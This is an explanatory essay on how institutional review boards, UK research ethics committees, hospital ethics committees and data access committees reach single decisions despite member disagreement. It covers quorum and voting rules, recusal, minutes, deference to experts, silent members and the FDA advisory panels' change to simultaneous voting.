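# How institutional review boards handle disagreement among their own members

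## The committees, their decisions and the kinds of disagreement

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects in the United States before the research starts. Its members decide by reading the study's written plan, called the protocol. They come from different professions and often disagree, sometimes about what a drug is likely to do and sometimes about whether it is right to ask sick or poor people to take it, but the researcher still needs one answer. Hospital ethics committees, which deal with disputes about patient care, and data access committees, which control who may use sensitive data such as genomes, have the same problem.

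An AI developer is in a similar position when its staff disagree about what a model should do, refuse or say in some class of situations. Part of that disagreement is about values, which testing cannot resolve. The company still has to release a model that behaves in one way, so it needs a procedure for deciding between conflicting views.

### Research boards in the US and the UK

The Common Rule, the federal regulation on human subjects research, covers studies that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, apart from some exempt categories such as research on ordinary classroom teaching. *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2017), the text of the rule, requires an IRB to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, and at least one mainly nonscientific concerns. At least one must have no tie to the institution, personally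 or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can invite outside experts, who do not vote.

Investigators submit proposed studies to the IRB and cannot begin them until it approves. University or hospital officials may stop a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not allow one to proceed without its approval.

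Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, argues that to approve a study, an IRB need only find its balance of risk and benefit good enough for people to be offered the choice of taking part. Members can therefore approve a study they would not join themselves, which makes agreement easier than if they had to vote on whether the study is a good idea.

The British equivalent is the research ethics committee (REC). Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), which took effect on April 28, members are unpaid volunteers and include lay people with no professional involvement in research. An appointing authority in each UK nation chooses them, rather than the researcher's employer. The committee's decision is called an "opinion", and a project that needs REC review cannot start without a favourable one.

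### Hospital ethics committees

Hospital ethics committees grew out of a 1976 New Jersey Supreme Court case, in which the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, a woman in a permanent coma, asked to end her life support. According to DiNova's *Hospital Ethics Committees* (2020), the court recommended that the state's hospitals set up committees to review such dilemmas. They became common in the mid to late 1980s, and since 1992 the main US accrediting body has required hospitals to have a way to resolve ethical dilemmas in patient care. Committees have three to thirty members, with an average of twelve to sixteen. Most include physicians, nurses and social workers, and many add administrators or clergy.

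These committees respond to requests for consultation from staff, patients or people who speak for patients, rather than reviewing submitted protocols. A request may come before or after the decision is made. It might concern whether to continue with a breathing tube, or who should decide for a patient too sick to speak.

In most cases the committee only advises. The American Medical Association's *Ethics Committees in Health Care Institutions* (2022) calls on committees to act as advisors and educators. It states that neither patients nor doctors should have to accept a recommendation, but that doctors who depart from one should explain their reasoning.

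New York law requires every hospital to have an ethics review committee or share one. The committee's advice is generally nonbinding, according to the New York State Senate's *Ethics review committees* (2025). The exceptions are certain decisions to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, including some that a surrogate makes for a patient. The committee approves or disapproves these decisions and must give its reasons in writing.

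In Texas, when the medical team considers life-sustaining treatment inappropriate and the patient or family disagrees, an ethics committee may hear both sides. If the committee agrees with the team, the hospital then has a set number of days to find somewhere to transfer the patient, according to the Texas Hospital Association's *End-of-Life Care in Texas Hospitals*.

### Data access committees

A genome can identify the person it came from, and people who gave samples may have consented only to certain uses. Archives therefore restrict access to much of this data and release it on request. The scientists who collected the data used to decide who could use it. Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015), in *From the principles of genomic data sharing to the practices*, describe a move toward independent committees, which are more likely to be fair when the collector and the applicant may be rivals.

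Researchers who want data apply to a data access committee (DAC), and may have to supply a list of recent publications and a description of the proposed research. Some committees belong to a large funder, such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and others to a single study or consortium. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, which reports what committee members around the world told researchers, 57% of the committees received fewer than ten requests a month and 17% received more than a hundred.

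Membership is harder to describe because no rule like the Common Rule's sets it. The access committee of Generation Scotland, a large population biobank, includes clinical academics, ethicists, data scientists and people from health service research offices and university technology transfer offices. *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance* gives this example and finds that many access committees, if not most, remain expert-led even where patients or the public have seats. Outsiders often cannot tell who decides. Shabani and colleagues looked at 212 committees listed by the European Genome-phenome Archive and found that most entries gave only a contact person.

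These committees mainly check whether a request meets the conditions attached to the data. They usually leave the ethics of the proposed research to the applicant's own IRB or REC, though some ask for proof of its approval and a few review the ethics again themselves. Some interviewees in *Anonymization, accountability, and access*, a study of networks that share health data across institutions, wanted the contributing institutions to delegate the decision entirely to a central committee, so that nobody would have to consult each institution about every request.

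What happens after a committee refuses a request is a better guide to whether its decisions are binding than its title. The Data Trust Committee of PIONEER, a British hub for data on acute care, is formally advisory, but *Infrastructure and operating processes of PIONEER* states that the hub may not share data if the committee declines to support a request. If the committee supports the request, the hub releases the data as long as contractual safeguards are in place.

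### The available decisions

The Common Rule gives an IRB authority to approve research, require changes or disapprove. In practice there are four outcomes, because a board can require changes either by approving a study with modifications or by deferring it. The University of Rochester, which lists all four for its researchers, warns that study teams often don't understand the difference between approval with modifications and deferral.

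Before approving a study, a board must find that the risks are as low as sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the benefits, that the selection of subjects is equitable, and that the arrangements for consent, safety monitoring and privacy are adequate. Under 2010 guidance from HHS, the US health department, a board that can make all these findings on the assumption that the researcher will meet stated conditions may approve the study at once and leave the chair to check the conditions later. Otherwise, it must disapprove the study or defer it to another full meeting. A board that disapproves a study must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond.

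| Outcome | IRB | UK research ethics committee | NIH data access committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Approve | Favourable opinion | Approve |
| Yes, on conditions | Approve with conditions | Favourable opinion subject to conditions | No separate category |
| Not yet | Defer or table | Provisional opinion | Return for revision |
| No | Disapprove | Unfavourable opinion | Disapprove |

British guidance is slightly inconsistent about which decision means "not yet". The Health Research Authority, which runs the English committees, includes the provisional opinion in its list of decisions for applicants. The 2026 policy omits it from the main list and uses the conditional opinion when the committee needs more information, although another passage still provides for provisional opinions.

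Hospital ethics committees do not fit the table because, unlike IRBs, they do not always have to reach a single decision. The New York statute allows them to advise on the ethical aspects of care, make a recommendation, or help resolve a dispute, and only the recommendation calls for a single verdict. A committee whose members are split can still give useful advice by explaining both positions to the family and the doctors, who then decide.

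### Facts, rules and values

Members of an IRB may disagree about facts, such as how likely a new drug is to cause serious bleeding. HHS gives a simple example of a missing fact, in which a protocol does not make clear whether the study will exclude people who took aspirin in the 14 days before enrollment. The board cannot judge the bleeding risk until it knows this, and a short reply from the investigator may be all it needs.

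Members can also agree on the facts and disagree about what a rule means. Under the Common Rule, research is "minimal risk" if the harm or discomfort expected from it is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. The definition doesn't specify whose daily life counts. Members reviewing a long brain scan of a child may all accept the same estimate of its risks, but one may compare them with the daily life of a healthy child and another with that of a seriously ill child. The answer matters because a single experienced reviewer can approve some kinds of minimal-risk research without a full meeting. Resolving this disagreement takes a ruling rather than more data about scanners. The board can adopt one interpretation and keep to it, or a regulator can issue guidance.

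Members can also agree on the facts but disagree about values. For example, a study might pay parents at a clinic in a poor district to bring in their toddlers for weekly blood draws. All the members agree that the draws hurt but do no lasting harm, that the results would benefit children in general, and that richer parents would refuse. One member thinks it unjust for poor children to bear the burden just because richer parents would refuse it. Another thinks it condescending to deny poor parents an offer they can judge for themselves. The Common Rule requires "equitable" selection of subjects and particular care with economically disadvantaged people, but both members can claim to be applying it, so the board must decide what "equitable" means in this case.

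More information can settle a factual disagreement by showing that at least one member was mistaken, but it may not be available before the board has to decide. Often nobody knows how common a side effect is, and researchers are proposing the trial to find out. The board then has to act on an estimate, and how much uncertainty a volunteer should face is partly a question of values.

In the blood-draw case, the members already agree on the facts. New information could still matter, because the objection would weaken if richer families turned out to be signing up just as readily. But when members agree about what will happen and to whom, any remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give to fairness, to parents' freedom and to the benefit for other children. Rosenfeld makes the general point that this kind of balancing is never a matter of fact alone. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement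 of principles behind the US rules, says that its principles cannot always resolve a problem "beyond dispute". Rosenfeld observes that if they could, one well-trained person could do the work and no committee would be needed.

Real cases tend to involve both facts and judgments about what is acceptable. HHS gives the example of a board that asks an investigator to justify giving a placebo to people with a serious illness when a treatment exists. The investigator may reply with facts about how well the treatment works, but will also argue that withholding it is acceptable, and members may read that argument carefully and remain unconvinced.

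### Five ways to reach one decision

Committees use five methods to reach a decision when members disagree, often more than one in the same case. Voting lets a fixed share of the members, usually a majority, decide. Consensus is an outcome that every member can accept, even if it is nobody's first choice. Postponement, which IRBs call deferral or tabling, delays the decision until the committee receives specified information or changes. Deference means adopting the judgment of another person or body in place of one's own, as when a board follows its only cardiologist. Escalation sends an unresolved case to a body with more authority.

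Consensus is easy to confuse with unanimity, in which all members vote the same way whether or not they agree on the reasons. A unanimous vote may come from real agreement or from deference. Rosenfeld notes that a few people often dominate board discussions because of their authority, expertise or personality.

All five methods deal with disagreement within one committee. A board's own procedures will not reveal inconsistency between committees. One board can unanimously approve a protocol that another unanimously rejects, so neither board's minutes will show any dissent. Researchers have repeatedly documented such variation, which causes trouble for sponsors who have to satisfy conflicting demands.

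Some variation between boards is defensible. A small hospital without an intensive care unit may have good reason to turn down a trial that a large one accepts. Rosenfeld considers such a difference a sign of good decision-making when it rests on different facts and is clearly explained, and objects only to arbitrary variation. He worries just as much about boards that agree when their circumstances differ.

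## Voting rules, quorums and the record of dissent

US regulations set numerical requirements for only one of the five methods, voting. An IRB that reviews a study at a full meeting needs a quorum, meaning enough members present for its decision to count. The Common Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2020), sets the quorum at a majority of the board's members, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. Approval then requires the votes of a majority of the members present. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates trials of drugs and medical devices, uses the same wording in its regulations, according to *Quorum* (2025), UCSD's training slides for board members.

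### Counting the members present

HHS works out the quorum for boards of different sizes in guidance it issued with the FDA in 2017. A board of 10 needs 6 members present, and a board of 15 needs 8. When 8 are present, 5 votes approve a study, so a third of the full board can be enough. A board of 5, the smallest the rule allows, needs 3 members present, and 2 of them can approve a study.

Approval requires a majority of the members present, including those who abstain, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If 8 members of a 15-member board attend, and 4 vote to approve a study, 1 votes against and 3 abstain, the study is not approved, because 4 is only half of 8.

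Because approval requires a majority of the members present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, even though members who abstain often don't object to the study. Einstein IRB's *What To Expect at an IRB Meeting*, a guide for members at a New York medical school, gives two examples of people who might abstain: someone who left the room during the discussion and someone who doesn't understand the study. With 9 members present, 5 votes are enough to approve a study, but if a tenth arrives and abstains, the board needs 6. Undecided members who don't want to obstruct a study would do better to stay away, as long as the board has a quorum without them.

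A failed vote to approve is also different from a decision to disapprove. In the example, only one member opposed the study, so a motion to disapprove it would probably fail too. The board would have to keep discussing the study, or defer it and ask the investigator for whatever information the three abstainers lacked.

Members with a conflicting interest, such as a role in the study, are recused, meaning they leave the meeting during the discussion and vote. HHS tells boards not to count recused members toward the quorum or record them as abstaining. Whether a member abstains or is recused can change the outcome. Suppose 10 members of a 15-member board attend, and 5 favor a study, 4 oppose it and 1 does not vote. If the tenth member abstains, the study fails because 5 of 10 is not a majority. If the tenth member is recused, the study passes with 5 votes out of 9.

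Recusal can also leave a board without a quorum. If exactly 8 of the 15 members attend and one has a conflict of interest, only 7 remain and they cannot vote on that study. Boards can guard against this by appointing alternates, who may step in for a recused member.

### From motion to vote

Federal rules do not prescribe the order of a meeting, so boards write their own procedures. Parkview's *SOP* (2025), from an Indiana hospital system, adapts a template from the consulting firm Huron. The chair opens the meeting by asking whether anyone has a conflict of interest with any item on the agenda. When the board reaches a study for which a member has a conflict, the other members may question that member, who then leaves the room or the call.

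If the board has brought in a consultant, they present next, followed by the member who reviewed the science. Another member, the primary reviewer, leads the board through the approval criteria. The members work out which criteria the study meets, which it fails, and which it would meet if the investigator made specific changes.

Members make a motion only after this. They can move to approve the study, require modifications, defer it or disapprove it. If the board cannot yet approve a study, it defers it when it has recommendations that might make the study approvable, and disapproves it when it has none.

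For anything other than plain approval, the primary reviewer states the members' reasons. The chair invites further discussion, calls the vote and votes as an ordinary member. A motion passes if more than half of the members present vote for it, which takes 6 votes with either 10 or 11 present. A motion fails on a 5–5 split, so the procedure needs no tie-breaker and has none.

This order gives a dissatisfied member an alternative to voting no. Someone who thinks a consent form plays down a side effect can ask for new wording. If the others agree, the change becomes part of the motion, so a unanimous vote may follow a long argument.

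Members must take part in the meeting for their votes to count. They can join by phone or video if they received the documents in advance, but HHS does not allow them to vote by email beforehand or send a colleague to vote for them. The board may consider an absent member's written opinion, but it does not count as a vote.

If the only nonscientist steps out, voting stops, even if more than half the members are still there. This rule guarantees that a nonscientist is present for every vote, but the scientists can ignore and outvote that member on every study.

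### Canada and the UK

Canada's three federal research agencies share a research ethics policy, TCPS 2. Its chapter on ethics boards, *Governance of Research Ethics Review* (2022), sets no national voting threshold. Under the policy, each board should establish its own way of reaching decisions, such as seeking consensus and voting only if that fails.

In Canada, a quorum depends on which members are present as well as how many. Institutions write their own quorum rules, but these must keep the required mix of members: two with expertise in the relevant research, one who knows ethics, one community member with no tie to the institution and, for biomedical research, one who knows the law. Decisions made without a quorum are not valid.

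TCPS 2 also has a procedure for cases where most members find a study acceptable but a minority considers it unethical. The board should try to reach consensus, perhaps by consulting the researcher, getting outside advice or taking more time to think. If the members still disagree, they decide by the process they agreed on earlier, and they may tell the researcher what the minority thought. The policy has no matching procedure for a minority that wants to approve a study the majority finds unethical, but a researcher facing refusal does hear all the reasons and can reply before the decision is final.

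The UK Health Departments Research Ethics Service's *Standard Operating Procedures for Research Ethics Committees* (2025) gave British committees more detailed instructions. Members were to reach unanimous decisions by consensus wherever possible. Otherwise, they were to vote by show of hands, with the decision going to a simple majority of the members present and entitled to vote. The chair could break a tie with a casting vote, but was first supposed to look for a more consensual solution.

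That was version 7.7 of the procedures. The Health Research Authority issued version 8 on April 28, 2026, to reflect changes in clinical trial regulation, and has since replaced it with version 8.1, so the current wording on votes may differ. The policy that took effect on April 28 sets the quorum at five members, including the chair and at least one lay member. It also gives committees 30 days from a valid application to give an initial outcome, as the UK Health Departments explain.

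| | US | Canada | UK (version 7.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before a vote | Not required | Board should attempt it if a minority finds the study unethical | Wherever possible |
| Votes needed | Majority of members present | Each board decides | Simple majority of members present and entitled to vote |
| Tied vote | Study not approved | No national rule | Chair may give a casting vote |
| Minority view | Minutes give the vote count and summarize disputes | Minutes give dissents and reasons; board may tell the researcher | Minutes record formal dissent; letter to the researcher leaves it out |

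The rule for ties determines which side prevails when a board splits evenly. In the US, a tied vote means the board has not approved the study, so the members who oppose it get their way, at least for the moment. Where the chair has a casting vote, the result depends on the chair.

Version 7.7 was also more flexible about conflicts of interest than the US rule. If a member was the study's chief investigator or another key investigator, the application normally went to a different committee. If a member had another interest that the committee considered material, the committee could send them out, let them stay to answer questions without voting, or let them take a full part in the review.

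### What a higher threshold does

In the 1970s, US boards differed over whether to vote and how much agreement approval required. Bradford Gray, Robert Cooke and Arnold Tannenbaum surveyed IRBs at 61 institutions for a national commission on research ethics, interviewing more than 800 board members and more than 2,000 investigators, and published the results in *Science* in 1978. Half the boards took formal votes, according to the summary in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. Two-thirds accepted approval by a majority, and one-fourth required unanimity. The survey covered research that boards reviewed in 1974 and 1975, well before the Common Rule, so it is poor evidence of what boards do today.

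In theory, that choice should have a large effect. Suppose nine members decide independently and each has a 70% chance of approving a given study. If approval must be unanimous, the study passes about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). If the board requires 80% approval, as a data access committee might, the study needs at least eight votes and passes about 20% of the time. Under a simple majority, it needs only five votes and passes 90% of the time.

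The same calculation for less and more popular studies gives these chances of approval:

| Rule for nine members | Votes needed | Each member 30% likely to approve | Each member 70% likely | Each member 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 10% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 8 | 0.04% | 20% | 77% |
| Unanimity | 9 | 0.002% | 4% | 39% |

A strict voting rule almost never lets through a study that most members dislike, but it blocks many that most members support. Requiring unanimity, for example, would block more than half of the studies that each member is 90% likely to approve.

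Rounding matters on boards this small. An 80% rule requires eight votes on a board of either nine or ten, so adding a tenth member raises the chance of approval from 20% to 38% if each member independently has a 70% chance of voting to approve. Under a simple majority, the tenth member raises the requirement from five votes to six, and the chance of approval falls from 90% to 85%.

Real boards don't behave like this, because their members don't vote independently. They read the same protocol, and most will spot the same glaring problem or find little wrong. At the meeting they hear the same reviewer present it and hear one another's objections before they vote. In a show of hands, they can also see how their colleagues are voting. A dominant member can sway several votes.

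In the extreme case, all nine members always agree, approving 70% of studies and rejecting the other 30%. Each member is still 70% likely to approve a study picked at random, but the board now approves 70% of studies under any of the three rules. The threshold matters less as members' votes become more correlated.

The limited evidence available suggests that real boards are near this extreme. Rowan Chlebowski (1984) examined a year of decisions by one teaching hospital's IRB, covering 168 new protocols and 138 continuing reviews. According to the National Academies, the board was unanimous in 97% of cases. If nine members voted independently, each would need about a 99.7% chance of approving any given study to produce that much unanimous approval. Much more likely, the members influenced one another, or most of the studies were easy to agree on by the time of the vote. The board approved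 64% of the new protocols with comments and deferred 8%, so it did not approve everything without question.

This evidence comes from a single hospital more than forty years ago. But if other boards are at all similar, the formal threshold directly decides only a small number of contested studies. It may still affect how members argue, since a lone objector has much more bargaining power on a board that requires unanimity.

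### What the minutes record

Federal rules require an IRB's minutes to show who attended, what the board decided, how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, and why the board required changes to a study or disapproved it. The minutes must also summarize how the board discussed and resolved "controverted issues", the points on which its members disagreed.

In its guidance, HHS lists common failures, including minutes that describe a vote only as "passed unanimously". A regulator reading that phrase cannot tell how many people voted or whether the board had a quorum. An acceptable entry for a meeting of 15 members might record 12 votes for, 1 against, 1 abstention and 1 recusal. The votes and abstentions have to add up to the number of members who were present and had no conflict of interest, in this case 14.

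The minutes don't have to say how each member voted, and HHS does not expect a transcript. This protects members who oppose a colleague's study, but it can make dissent hard to interpret. If a lone dissenter explains the vote and others argue back, the summary of disputed issues should cover the exchange, but if the dissenter says nothing, the minutes may show only that there was one vote against.

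Many boards struggle with how much detail to include in their minutes, according to HHS. Under its guidance, members may resolve a dispute by talking further, asking the investigator or sponsor for clarification, or voting. Minutes that record which of these happened are more useful than a vote count alone, because they show whether a member was persuaded or outvoted and the board can consult them when it reviews a similar study.

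Under version 7.7 of the British procedures, members who disagreed with a decision could have their names, formal dissent and reasons recorded in the minutes. The minutes did not otherwise attribute statements to individuals, and committees did not routinely disclose the minutes to applicants. In Canada, the minutes must document any dissents and the reasons for them, and the board may also tell the researcher the minority's position. This could help the researcher fix a problem that most of the board was willing to overlook. It also reveals that the approval was contested, which a British applicant would not have learned from the opinion letter.

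### Starting without a rule

A committee that no regulation covers can easily begin work without settling how it will make decisions. *The Ethics of Innovation* (Benka, 2021) describes how this happened at the Alliance for Contraception in Cats & Dogs, a US nonprofit. The Alliance wanted to test a patch of tiny needles that marks an animal with an ear tattoo. The test involved five pets belonging to the veterinarian who would apply the patches. A university animal-research committee would review the study, but the Alliance thought such committees were a poor fit for work on pets in people's homes. It therefore set up its own six-member ethics board to review the plan first.

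The board met twice by conference call, for 90 minutes each time. In the first meeting, the question arose of whether it decided by consensus or by majority vote. Nobody had settled this, although members disagreed on several issues, including some pivotal to the study's design. Nor had anyone established whether the board could stop the study or only give advice. No member had volunteered to be chair, so staff of the Alliance, whose study was under review, led the parts of the meeting they attended.

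The discussion was productive, the members reached general agreement, and the staff made most of the changes they asked for. Benka points out that this outcome was not guaranteed, and recommends deciding beforehand what authority a board has and what it will do when members disagree.

If four of the six members had wanted to go ahead and two had objected, the study would have passed by majority vote but failed under a rule of consensus. By the time anyone asked which rule applied, the members could have known which one favored their side, and their disagreement about the tattoos would have continued as a disagreement about procedure. A 3–3 split would have been even harder to resolve, because there was no chair to break the tie and no agreement on whether a tie meant the study could proceed.

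## How discussion turns disagreement into a unanimous vote

The Alliance's board never had to find out whether it worked by consensus or by majority, because its members ended up agreeing. IRB members usually end up agreeing too, even though their boards have a voting rule. Laura Stark, a social scientist, observed the full meetings of three IRBs for a year, recorded most of them, and interviewed most of the members. *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (Stark, 2012) reports that members typically began a meeting with serious disagreements about the protocols, but their final votes were almost always unanimous.

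In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, Stark argued that this agreement was real and that members "leave with genuine consensus". The most jarring dissent Stark saw was an abstention. These boards may have been more harmonious than most, though, because a chair whose meetings regularly turn into heated arguments is unlikely to let an observer record them. Six other boards had turned Stark down, and the chairs of the three that agreed were keen to help research on IRBs.

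Members who were losing an argument could also have given up and voted with the rest, and the vote count would have been the same.

### Whose knowledge counts

Stark calls the reasons members gave for their opinions "warrants" and sorts them into three kinds. Some were facts, as when a member cited a recent article that reported similar failure rates. Others came from personal experience, such as "my father would not understand this form". The rest came from professional experience, as when a member who had studied similar participants said that those participants had responded differently. In *Behind Closed Doors*, the book about this research, Stark describes board decisions as partly the product of members working out who had the most persuasive claim to knowledge. Once they had decided, they came to agree with that person's opinion.

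Professional experience tended to persuade members more than published figures or personal stories did, probably because the other two are easier to dismiss. Any member can ask whether a failure rate from elsewhere applies to this hospital's patients, and a story about someone's father concerns only one man. A cardiologist who has run several similar trials has seen many patients firsthand, and nobody else in the room may be able to check what the cardiologist says, so the claim is hard to dispute even if it is wrong.

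Deferring to the cardiologist makes sense when members disagree about how often a drug causes bleeding, but less sense when they disagree about values. None of Stark's three warrants is a moral argument as such. In the earlier example of paying poor parents to bring in toddlers for blood draws, a pediatrician might report that parents in similar studies never felt pressured by the money. That is useful evidence about pressure, but it doesn't settle whether poor children should bear a burden that richer parents would refuse. A member who thinks the study is unjust may have no article to cite and no experience running one like it. If members usually defer to professional experience, the pediatrician's remark could end the discussion of fairness too.

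Members without a relevant profession often focus on the consent form. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009) quotes an attorney who could not make sense of "the medical side of things" and so concentrated on whether the form fairly described the study and its risks. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* reports a survey of only 28 nonscientist members at the National Institutes of Health, of whom 89% replied. Nearly three-quarters of those who replied thought that reviewing the consent document was their primary duty. In *Nurture input from community members*, Bruce Gordon, who chairs an IRB in Nebraska, complains that these members tend to "get shunted" into such work because others expect them to be good at it.

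Lay members may well be good at reviewing the form, since a person with no medical training is better placed than an oncologist to notice that it is unreadable. But a lay member who reads only the form leaves the rest of the decision to other people.

Scientists on the board also defer to others. One reviewer told Lidz's team that the physicians more or less accept the science of NIH protocols without question, because "a lot of really good minds have already looked at this". If the other members then follow the physicians, a dozen votes in favor of a study's science may all depend on the funder's opinion.

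### Who speaks, and about what

A team including Lidz and Candilis set out to record two meetings at each of ten large US medical research centers. About half of the boards they approached declined. In *The Silent Majority* (2012), Candilis, Lidz and colleagues used data from eight centers to find out who spoke when boards discussed a protocol. They found that the chair and the primary reviewer contributed a great deal, while the other members contributed little.

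Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards might therefore do the job equally well. In some surveys, the average IRB has 15 or more members, at least three times the legal minimum. If three members do the talking and 12 follow them, a unanimous vote by a board of 15 reflects about as much independent judgment as one by a board of three. But the 12 may be silent because they read the protocol and found nothing to add, and Rosenfeld points out that a lack of discussion may simply mean that a study is straightforward.

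Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, also analyzed the discussion of 104 protocols at 20 meetings held at the ten centers between November 2006 and July 2009. For each protocol, they identified the relevant Common Rule criteria that the application had not adequately addressed and that the board therefore needed to raise. They then checked whether anyone raised them.

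| Criterion | Reviews in which the board needed to raise it | Reviews in which nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Risks compared with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimizing risks | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protection of vulnerable subjects | 55 | 7 (13%) |

Boards discussed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews, and in 92 they asked questions about it or requested changes.

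In the 52 reviews where the board never compared risks with benefits, discussion cannot have produced any agreement on that question. Members may have weighed the two privately and reached the same answer, or staff may have dealt with the matter before the meeting, which the recordings would not show. Or most members may never have considered the question.

Boards neglected fairness and the balance of risk and benefit more than any other criteria, and these are the two on which members' values are most likely to differ. In *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012), Lidz says that boards often take the benefit of research for granted, and that whether a study will teach anyone anything is "a really hard question" for them. On fairness, boards often didn't ask why some protocols excluded all vulnerable people. Lidz was still "consistently impressed" by the quality of the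 discussions the boards did have.

Community members, who have no tie to the institution, don't entirely fit the description of a silent majority. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, studied 17 meetings that community members attended and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Community members were rarely primary reviewers and were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than others in the same position. But they participated much more when they had no assignment, mostly by commenting on what the consent form disclosed. They seemed to offer a nonscientist's view of a study more than the views of any community.

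### The chair in British committees

British committees also give much of the work to a few people. At the meetings described in *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, two reviewers who had read the application closely led a preliminary discussion. The chair collected the members' questions, the researcher came in to answer them, and the committee then deliberated until it reached an opinion.

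In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, Sidaway, Collett and colleagues (2023) asked 151 members at three training days in 2022 how they arrive at their opinions. Members mentioned discussion most often, and always favorably. They said that committees commonly reached consensus, and several described the chair as quite influential. One group noted that some chairs ask, some tell, and some let the lead reviewer run the discussion, and that there is "occasionally voting if it comes to it".

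Most of the note-takers who summarized these conversations as bullet points worked for the Health Research Authority, which runs the committees, so members may have been reluctant to complain about a domineering chair. Still, the accounts suggest that the chair often decides how the committee will handle disagreement and whether it will vote.

### Persuasion, deference and silence

A member who arrives opposed to a study but votes for it may have heard a good argument, may have decided that a colleague knows better, or may still think the study is wrong but not want to make trouble. In Stark's account, members who accept an expert's warrant come to sincerely share the expert's view. This covers the first two possibilities but hardly allows for the third.

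Cooper and McNair (2017), in *The Science of Meetings*, think the third is common. Both have served on IRBs, and they wrote the piece as an advice column answering a letter from a chair. The chair's members have begun to say that if "Dr. X" wants to approve a protocol, they will go along with it, and the chair objects that some people in effect get more than one vote and others none. Cooper and McNair add that experienced chairs may have had members confess after a meeting that they hadn't really wanted to vote as they did.

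They give no figures, so it is impossible to tell how many unanimous votes involve a confession of this kind. Stark's evidence is more systematic but covers only three boards. Polling members privately before and after the discussion would help to separate the possibilities. If a member who disagreed with the public vote in the first poll agreed with it in the second, the discussion had changed the member's mind, whether by argument or by reputation. If the member still disagreed, they had gone along with the others.

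Rank is one reason for members to keep quiet. Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* reports on interviews in which 94% of lay members described positive experiences with the scientists on their boards, but 88% had occasionally experienced disrespect or intimidation. A lay member can have good experiences with most of the scientists and still have been belittled by one.

Members who feel junior may also assume that the doctors already know anything important they could add. Psychologists call the result a hidden profile, in which the group discusses what everyone knows and never hears what only one or two people know. Suppose a trial requires participants to stay at a clinic until seven in the evening. The doctors all drive to work, and only one lay member knows that the last bus leaves at six. If that member assumes that somebody has thought about transport, the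 board may unanimously approve a schedule that strands participants who rely on the bus.

Experiments show that groups can lose information in this way. Cooper and McNair describe one in which researchers asked people to estimate the temperature privately, then had them meet as a committee and agree on a figure. The average of the private estimates was almost always closer to the truth than the committee's answer. In other experiments, researchers polled members beforehand and varied who spoke first. The first speakers swayed people who had arrived with different opinions, an effect known as a cascade.

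Discussion can also push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Cautious people become more cautious together, and people comfortable with risk accept more of it than they would alone. A board that trusts investigators and a board that suspects them could therefore reach opposite unanimous votes on the same study.

These experiments apply most directly to disagreements about facts, such as a temperature that can be checked with a thermometer. No comparable measurement can show that a board gave too little weight to fairness. Still, if the first speaker can shift people's estimates of a number they could have judged for themselves, that speaker can probably also shift their sense of what is acceptable.

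Fatigue may have a similar effect, though the evidence is thin. British committees review four to six applications at a monthly meeting, and some members told Sidaway and colleagues that the meetings lacked breaks. A tired member with a mild objection to the last study of the day might let it go.

### What happened when drug panels changed how they vote

The best evidence from real committees comes from panels that advise the FDA on whether to approve new drugs and devices. These panels bring together doctors, statisticians and patient representatives to vote on whether a product's benefits justify its risks, though they are not ethics committees. Until the summer of 2007, members voted aloud one after another, explaining their votes as they went. Since then they have voted simultaneously, first by show of hands and later by pressing buttons, and have given their reasons afterwards.

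*Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) explains that the FDA feared early votes would sway later ones and that a member's comments during the vote could change how others understood the question. The votes remained public. Critics suspected panel members of being too close to drug companies, and nobody seriously proposed a secret ballot.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 panel meetings held between 1999 and 2016, before and after the change. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26%. After adjustment for differences between the meetings and questions, the later share was about 32%. Many of the earlier unanimous votes therefore seem to have depended on the procedure.

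Some members had copied one another, which could explain some of the unanimity. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord modeled 10,466 individual votes and estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account. However, only about 9% of the votes cast in sequence would have been different if the member had not seen the earlier votes. On a panel of eleven, the standard size, that is about one vote per question, which is enough to turn 10–1 into 11–0.

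*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* attributes more of the change to the discussions before the vote. People who expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before casting their own have less reason to take part in the debate. When the panels voted simultaneously, members had to find out beforehand what the others thought. They directed more of their questions to one another, shared the speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics. After the researchers accounted for this wider range, the voting method had no statistically significant effect on unanimity.

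The later panels also seem to have given better advice. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, 32.6% of those that panels reviewed before the change later received one, compared with 8.8% of those reviewed after it. The gap persisted in an analysis that accounted for the newer drugs having had less time on the market to show problems. But every panel switched at once, so there was no control group, and the FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time.

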